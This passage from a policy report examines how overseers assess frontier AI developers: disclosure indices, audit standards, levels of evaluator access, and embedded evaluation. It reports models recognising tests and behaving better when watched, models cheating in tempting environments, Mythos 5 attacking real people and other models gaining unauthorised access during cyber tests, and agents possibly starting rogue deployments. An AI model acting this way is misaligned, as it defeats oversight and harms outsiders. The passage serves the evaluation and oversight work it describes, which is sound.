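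The drop from 58 to 40 overstates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers added new indicators, on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, the low scores for use after release are a problem for an overseer who may have to withdraw a model, because that decision depends on who uses the model and what harm it is doing. Companies routinely collect this information.

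OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked in the middle of the index. IBM's lead is of limited use to an overseer worried about severe risks, because IBM does not build the most capable models. A regulator with little time should look first at the companies whose models could do the most damage, whatever their rank.

Disclosure about agents is worse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, documents 30 agents that carry out tasks with limited human involvement, drawing on public information and correspondence with developers. The index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

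Many of these agents run on another company's model, which may have a detailed system card. But that card won't describe the tools, accounts and permissions that the agent's developer adds. Even when one company develops both the model and the agent, the agent can come after the card. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and added an appendix on 29 September about Dots, agents that run on the model and can act continuously on a user's behalf. An overseer who read only the first version would not have learned about them from it.

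### Standards for reporting a test

The indices treat a safety test as one item among many. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what a report must contain before an outsider can interpret a test. It proposes a template based on a review of 25 papers on AI evaluation and interviews with 10 experts. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a system card, and it covers six features of a test. Whoever writes the card should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the test's limitations.

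They then scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 2 points for comprehensive information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The reports came from developers and from outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Feature | What the report should state | Average out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the test covers, its purpose, and when to repeat it | 1.25 |
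| Method | How the test works and how to read the score | 1.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the methods, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |
| Evaluators | Their expertise and track record | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | Level of access, safeguards on or off, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How someone chose the evaluators, and who paid them | 0.15 |

The overall average, including justifications, assumptions and limitations, was 0.86. None of the 20 reports fully described the evaluators' access, and 13 did not describe it at all. Seventeen left out both the choice of evaluators and their pay. These omissions matter because a finding of "no dangerous capability" may mean only that the testers had a few days and could not switch off the safeguards.

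Outside evaluators did not always report more than developers. Three METR reports scored between 0.78 and 0.89, close to the average, while two from the UK AI Security Institute scored 1.25. Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so it could report thoroughly but did not do so consistently. Reports by Mistral and DeepSeek scored lowest, at 0.22.

The sample ends in February 2025, and practice on access has since improved in at least some places. OpenAI's statements about safeguards in the Astra card and SecureBio's account of the variants it tested would both count towards a higher score. SecureBio also dates each stage of its work. It received access on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. These dates let an overseer judge how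 much testing was possible and how long OpenAI had to respond.

STREAM is a more specialised standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer should first explain which kind of attacker and which harmful activity the test represents. It should then describe the questions and scoring, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place and the effort testers made to bring out the model's full ability. The results should include the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and either a human baseline or a reason for not having one.

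STREAM also asks developers to report what result would have overturned their conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before deployment. Few other standards connect a test to a decision so directly. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic the first question. Answers to the second would show when results arrived too late to act on.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's biology exercise meet these standards fairly well, except in their conclusion. They include the number of participants, the scores, a comparison with an earlier model and problems with the software. The only baseline, however, comes from graders' estimates and participants' opinions. A control group working without the model would have provided stronger evidence that Mythos 5.2 saved 15 working days, since people may misjudge what they could have done alone.

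### What a disclosure score measures

An index counts what a developer discloses but does not test whether the information is true or whether an overseer can use it. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. An index that gives a point for publishing the scores would have given it both before and after the correction.

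Staufer and colleagues say they judged how thoroughly the reports described the tests, not how good the tests were. Under their method, a report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. This is reasonable for a measure of reporting, since the reader learns something important. But a developer that honestly describes the weaknesses of a poor test can score higher than one that says little about a rigorous test.

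Adding up points also hides how much each item matters to a particular decision. The transparency index weights every indicator equally, so a developer could gain several points by describing its data suppliers while leaving out the one test result that might justify delaying a release.

Close reading of individual documents has similar limits. A reader can find gaps and contradictions in what a company publishes, but can't know what the company's staff saw and left out. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, and does not evaluate the models. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta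 to find out how test results become public claims about safety. It points out that the evidence most important to a decision may stay inside the company.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a report has no information about access, an outsider cannot judge how hard the testers tried, however good the test was. The scores are therefore much more useful for deciding which reports to send back with questions than for deciding which models are safe.

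### Why developers withhold information

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report contained no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Developers still give both reasons for withholding information. Rivals could copy a successful method, and so could people who would use it without safeguards. Publishing a working attack can help criminals, and publishing test questions about dangerous biology can spread the knowledge that the test is meant to protect.

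Developers also have reason to keep harmless test questions secret. Once the questions are on the internet, later models may train on them, and a good score will then mean little. Similarly, a model that has read about a test designed to tempt it to misbehave may recognise the test. Staufer and colleagues also cite contracts, intellectual property and the privacy of individual testers as obstacles to disclosure, and suggest redactions or anonymous summaries in those cases. Lawsuits over copyrighted training data probably make companies more cautious too, though companies have little reason to say so.

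These reasons are sound for some items and irrelevant to others:

| Information | Good reasons to withhold it | What a developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training data and methods | Competition; risk of helping careless or hostile developers | Whether the tests resembled the training |
| Dangerous or secret test questions | Misuse; later models may train on them | Number and type of questions, scoring method, results |
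| Working attacks on safeguards | Criminals could reuse them | Success rate, number of attempts, whether a fix worked |
| Testers' identities | Privacy and personal safety | Expertise, who chose them, who paid |
| Start of internal use | Competition, before release | The date, once the model is public |
| Safeguard settings, number of runs, uncertainty | Hardly any | All of it |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Hardly any | The threshold, in words if not in numbers |

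The competitive argument for withholding information is strongest for training methods, where a few pages could save a rival months of work. It is weak for most facts about testing. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that OpenAI ran a jailbreak test without its classifiers, and OpenAI publishes this anyway. It would also learn little from how long staff used Astra before its release, though advance notice of a new model could be valuable.

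Security is a better reason for withholding information, but it usually justifies withholding only details. A developer can report that an outside team got past its monitoring, how often the team succeeded and whether the problem has been fixed, without revealing how the team did it. If even the success rate would help an attacker before the fix is ready, the developer can send it to a regulator first and publish it later.

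Developers could write down before testing which findings would worry them most and how they would respond. They could reasonably object to letting a fixed number decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold, because staff weigh many kinds of evidence together, and especially for new risks, where nobody yet knows which test is best. But Anthropic, for example, could still have stated what feasibility score from its biology exercise would have led it to reconsider. Publishing that score would not help anyone build a weapon. It would mainly disadvantage the company, which would find it harder to explain away a bad result.

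## What can be learned by testing the model

An overseer who finds a system card too vague can ask to test the model. What the overseer can learn from the tests depends heavily on the access the developer grants.

Much of the later work on this problem builds on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly sent prompts and read the replies. Calls for audits rarely specified what access auditors should get, and some companies had lobbied to limit it. Casper and colleagues concluded that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, and that auditors need deeper access whenever the decision calls for closer scrutiny. In a 2025 review, Staufer and colleagues found that reporting on access was still poor.

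### Black-box access

Even when evaluators can only query a model and read its outputs, a developer can give them several privileges that customers lack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list these:

- the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers
- checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training
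- a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests
- a switch that turns off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

All of this still counts as black-box access, because the evaluator never sees the model's internal values.

With these privileges, an evaluator can run benchmarks, set the model long tasks and try to talk it into misbehaving. The helpful-only version is especially useful for measuring capabilities, because an evaluator can learn little about a model's knowledge of dangerous biology if it refuses every question on the subject. Evaluators can also switch off the classifiers to see how much of the protection comes from them, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Reading the chain of thought can help an evaluator tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or is deliberately underperforming.

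*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access. It compares this with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the learned values), all of which can expose problems early. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", which ended up spreading misinformation and toxic posts. An auditor who had seen that rule might have questioned it years before a whistleblower made it public. But developers can produce very different models from the same data, procedure or skeleton, so an auditor has to test the trained model to learn how it behaves.

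Black-box testing also exposes few trade secrets and works before release. An auditor can run the same test on models from different companies, which the dispute over Fable 5 required.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that testing cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To learn that, an overseer needs company records and interviews. Casper and colleagues add that the results depend on which inputs the evaluator thinks of trying. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

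The two papers disagree mainly about where to start. Cen and Alur would start with black-box access and add only what each question requires. They think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit that must work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. That argument is good when a regulator has thousands of hiring tools to check, but much weaker for the few most capable models, where a tailored audit costs little compared with the possible harm.

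### What a clean result shows

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests, chosen at random from the ways people really use a model, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The true failure rate could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of up to about 0.3%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that could mean up to about 30,000 failures a day.

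For larger numbers of tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of clean tests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, an evaluator would need about 30 million clean tests. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses would happen about 1,000 times a day, but an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. Giving 30,000 usable answers about weapons a day would be a catastrophe, whereas bad recipes at the same rate would be a nuisance.

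How much testing is enough also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it must supply the evidence. If an overseer presumes that a model is safe until somebody finds a failure, 1,000 tests without a failure are enough to clear it. If the developer has to show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. The same 1,000 results would therefore clear the model under the first rule but not under the second, so an overseer should choose the rule before seeing the results.

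Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because evaluators write the prompts themselves and often reuse them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, and the choice of model only 10–18%. If an evaluator's 1,000 tests are 50 prompts sent 20 times each, and each prompt gives the same result every time, the evaluator has only 50 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

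### Grey-box and white-box access

Grey-box access can make some rare failures easier to find. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and software then picks one. A black-box evaluator sees only the result, but a grey-box evaluator may also see the probabilities. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a dangerous request, the evaluator can read that chance without waiting for the answer to appear. This works less well for long replies, since a model can phrase the same harmful advice in many ways. It also works only for prompts that someone has tried.

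Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access when the evaluator supplies the training examples but does not control the training method. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. An overseer worried about theft should want this test, because a thief with the weights could fine-tune the model too. The test matters just as much for models that customers can fine-tune or download.

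Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, so an overseer cannot tell from the label "grey-box" whether an evaluator could fine-tune the model. A report should list what the evaluators could do.

With white-box access, an evaluator can retrain the model towards any objective and see its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or to the model would affect the output. Gradients let a computer search for failures systematically, while a black-box tester must rely much more on trial and error. White-box evaluators can also study which internal patterns correspond to ideas such as honesty, and examine the safety classifiers separately from the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares working without such tools to doing biology without a microscope.

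There is good evidence that deeper access changes what testers find, though most of it comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Che and colleagues, in which testers who could work with a model's internals (white-box access) found weaknesses more effectively than testers who could only query it (black-box access). Some harmful capabilities did not show up in black-box tests. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed commercial model with full white-box access. For those models, the best evidence comes from the developers' own experiments.

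Even with white-box access, an evaluator may find an internal pattern that tends to appear when a model deceives people, but be unable to prove that the model is deceiving anyone in a particular case. The weights also don't show which tools and permissions the developer gives the model, or whether the developer's staff ignored a warning. Taylor, a UK AISI researcher giving a personal view, thinks that when a model has been built with hidden goals it is aware of, investigators can usually find them, for instance by white-box methods. But he thinks researchers may be "playing on easy-mode today", and that more capable models will be harder to examine.

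### When the model recognises a test

The calculation about 1,000 clean tests assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Cen and Alur count this consistency as a strength of black-box audits, arguing that people who make hiring decisions can hide their prejudices from an auditor, whereas the results for an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Evaluation awareness removes that guarantee, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities.

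Sometimes a model's output makes it obvious that it suspects a test. In October 2025, Fortune reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its evaluators, "I think you're testing me", during a test of whether it would flatter people's political views. The evaluators admitted that the test was "somewhat clumsy", but because of the model's remark, they at least knew to treat the result with caution.

Later models recognise tests more often and mention it less. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that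 it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. But suppose the worst case, in which it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests and never in ordinary use, only 40 of the evaluator's 1,000 tests would reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour. If all 40 were clean, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7%, which allows some 700,000 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. If the model recognised every test, clean results would reveal nothing about its ordinary behaviour, however many there were.

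An overseer therefore needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. The best way to find out is to change what the model believes and measure the effect. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI's o3 and describes the results in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Removing the passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment requires the ability to edit the model's reasoning while it is working.

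Editing the reasoning does not help when a model's suspicions don't appear in it. In tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found awareness of being tested in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time and unspoken signs of it in the internal values 6.5% of the time. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding in Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights are public, using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, to separate test prompts from real-world ones. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, as it later did in Mythos 5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Suppressing these signals might also disturb other parts of a model, so the results only estimate how the model would behave if it thought the situation was real.

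The effect was bigger in a rough experiment on a newer model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its near-zero scores in most of the other environments designed to tempt it probably made it look more honest than it was.

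Developers could publish this kind of comparison routinely. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an overseer cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

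A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real, though good behaviour in a suspected test deserves much less weight.

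### Who is asking

Models may also respond to the tester's identity. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published *User awareness in frontier models* with the non-profit laboratory Transluce. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, mostly by changing the name, email address and job description visible to the model. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI, and another quarter were ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline.

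The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude stated 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had predicted, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Claude mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of 14,066 trials. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and found that confidence was lower with Askell in 22.

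Evaluators are often AI safety researchers, the group that produced the largest shifts in the study. They could repeat some tests under ordinary names, though this would not show how a model treats a minister or a chief executive. The study shows that models can adapt to an evaluator without this appearing in their reasoning, but it doesn't suggest that the evaluator's identity would reverse the result of a typical safety test.

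Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, would rather observe models when they haven't detected that they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not help people anticipate new problems. Krywko quotes both in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Steinhardt's objection matters most before a release, when there may be no real conversations to sample, but after release, records of ordinary use are probably the best check on whether the tests were realistic.

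### Access levels and the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluators to get "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. It also refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues try to make these terms concrete. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it (a form of outside-the-box access) and time, and combine the three into three levels of access.

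| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Term in the Code | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions and a switch for the classifiers | System prompt and tools; outline of training topics; the developer's assertions about its own tests; description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates, low-risk models |
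| AL2 | Adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and classifier responses | Adds deployment settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Adds all internal values, custom retraining and direct access to the classifiers | Adds breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

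The three dimensions are only partly interchangeable. Access to output probabilities can save time, because an evaluator needs fewer samples for a precise estimate. But an evaluator with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation, and even the complete training data would not make a hidden trigger easy to find by sending prompts.

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply. In January 2026 they classed white-box access as beyond the state of the art because outsiders had not yet tried it on closed models. Four months later, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need white-box access for state-of-the-art tests of loss of control, because black-box results can no longer be trusted when a model may recognise the test. A developer that follows Charnock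 and colleagues could therefore offer AL2 access and consider itself up to date, while Apollo would find the same access inadequate.

Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from the access it is asking for, but its best proposal is modest. It would give outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For example, if Anthropic relies on an experiment that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, an outsider should be able to repeat it. This would also keep the standard current without regulators rewriting a list of techniques every few months.

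### How long evaluators get

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had far less time. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no leading developer that gave outsiders more than 20 business days. Judged by length of access, many evaluations did not even reach AL1.

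SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for 15 weekdays but had OpenAI's updated versions of the model for only the last six. A longer evaluation can make this problem worse, because the developer has more time to change the model while the evaluators are still testing the old version. An overseer should ask both how long the evaluation lasted and how long the evaluators had the version due for release.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software that a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that went wrong. Stronger safeguards also take longer to test. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours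 for a later generation of models. They still found a way around the protections of every system they tested. A time limit that was long enough for an older model may therefore make a newer one look safer than it is.

### Security

Deeper access gives more people the means to harm the developer or the public. Output probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and internal values can help them reconstruct parts of it, possibly including the weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and criminals could use notes on how to get past a classifier. An evaluator who works for several developers might also carry technical secrets from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell add that hostile states could attack the connection during a remote evaluation. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but in March 2025 they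 considered this not yet feasible.

Many of these risks have familiar remedies. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators can run any analysis on it but cannot copy its weights. Developers can also give evaluators accounts that expire, log what they do, check their backgrounds and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Privacy-preserving software may eventually reduce how much each side has to trust the other. All this takes up the time of the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing that time through standard terms and a single contact person for evaluators. They conclude that AL2 access is unlikely to pose significant security risks.

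They reached that conclusion before the incidents of summer 2026, and their account of security covers people who leak or misuse a model, but not a model that causes harm during the test itself. UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when testing it, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one.

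Evaluators often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so the test environment has to contain the model instead. After its incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how the institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October, two months after reporting the incident. During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

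## Access to company records and staff

Even an evaluator with full white-box access and plenty of time learns only about the model. Much of the risk depends on facts about the company, including where staff use the model, who monitors it, what earlier tests found and how quickly each version improves on the last. An outsider can learn this only from the company's records or employees.

### What tests of the model leave out

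A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous as an agent with permission to change training code. An evaluator cannot learn from testing a model which jobs it does inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

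An outside evaluator can attack a monitoring system to see what gets past it, but has to ask the company whether the system covers every deployment and what staff do when it raises an alarm.

The record of earlier tests matters because a developer can keep changing a model until it passes. Suppose a test mistakenly passes 20% of badly behaved models, and a developer tries it on five bad versions in turn. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An overseer who sees only the final pass will greatly overestimate its strength as evidence, and won't know to ask what changed between the versions that failed and the one that passed.

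To measure how fast capabilities are growing, an outsider needs dated results from several models, including models the company never released. Suppose some capability doubles every four months and a company releases each model three months after staff begin using it. If the company's newest internal model is three months ahead of the released one on release day, it has about 1.7 times the capability the public can measure.

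### Questionnaires, documents and conversations

A questionnaire is the easiest way to ask about all this. An overseer can send the same questions to every company and repeat them later to compare the answers. METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5 was a small example. But the overseer has to know what to ask, because a company can answer every question accurately without mentioning a problem nobody asked about.

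Internal documents give an outsider more information. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. It published both its original review and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A reviewer can therefore get a developer to correct its argument. But the reviewer starts from the risks the developer chose to write about, and may not notice a missing one.

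Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing. Software can now search that many documents quickly, and METR has already used an AI system to go through GPT-5's reasoning. But an employee might quickly mention a test that staff never wrote up, which no document search would find.

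Employees can also be wrong or have a grievance, so an evaluator needs records to check what they say. The main advantage of working inside the company is that an evaluator can repeatedly consult both staff and records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which an outsider with only a finished model could rarely do.

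### METR's exercise with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most ambitious attempt so far to collect this kind of information from several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers, and it assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March. The exercise had five steps:

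1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
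5. METR wrote a public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The exercise assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at regular intervals, regardless of product releases. This suits an overseer deciding on internal deployment. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

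METR found that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but concluded that the agents could not have made those deployments hard to shut down.

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports to companies for approval. This time no company could veto the public report. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and it named several weak terms.

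Any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, without METR announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The option to leave also gave the four that stayed some bargaining power, because METR would have lost much of its material if one of them had left over a disputed passage.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

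METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that this affected the pilot's design and its own judgement calls, such as how hard to argue against a redaction.

METR still reached an uncomfortable conclusion under these terms, but they made it less useful to a regulator because it applied to the industry as a whole. A regulator who wanted to restrict internal deployment at one company would have needed to know which company had the weakest monitoring. METR may have been best placed to make that comparison, but it had good reasons of its own not to publish it.

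Evaluators accept other limits in exchange for access. Under the confidentiality rules METR described in February 2026, only staff who work directly on a non-public model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. METR also warns that confirming it does not have access to something can reveal a secret. Companies would probably share much less without such rules, but under them an evaluator who discovers something alarming can usually raise it only through the channels in its agreement with the company.

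### The offer of embedded access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. To check that they did, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

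Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" there too, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Details of the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people in the field.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 18 September a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

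Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company prefers this to publishing more. Evaluators would see information that Anthropic considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The public would have to trust the evaluators' judgement on whatever they could not publish, so it matters a great deal who the evaluators are and what they are allowed to say.

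### The evaluators' conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, a network of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about the terms on which such work should happen. More than 100 people signed at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

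- The evaluator is independent of the company and has full editorial control. It has no other significant business with the company, and its pay does not depend on its findings.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and covers only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
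- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they can count on funding even if they reach them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories want embedded evaluation to supplement public transparency and wider researcher access, not replace them. Some of them work for organisations that hope to be embedded. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and Transluce has since agreed to work inside OpenAI.

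The letter refers to an earlier and more detailed standard, AEF-1, which the Forum published in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist on matters such as ownership, employment and conflicts of interest. An evaluator fills in the checklist and publishes it with the evaluation results, as METR did for the Frontier Risk Report. Readers can then see the terms of an evaluation even if those terms were poor.

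### Negotiating the right to publish

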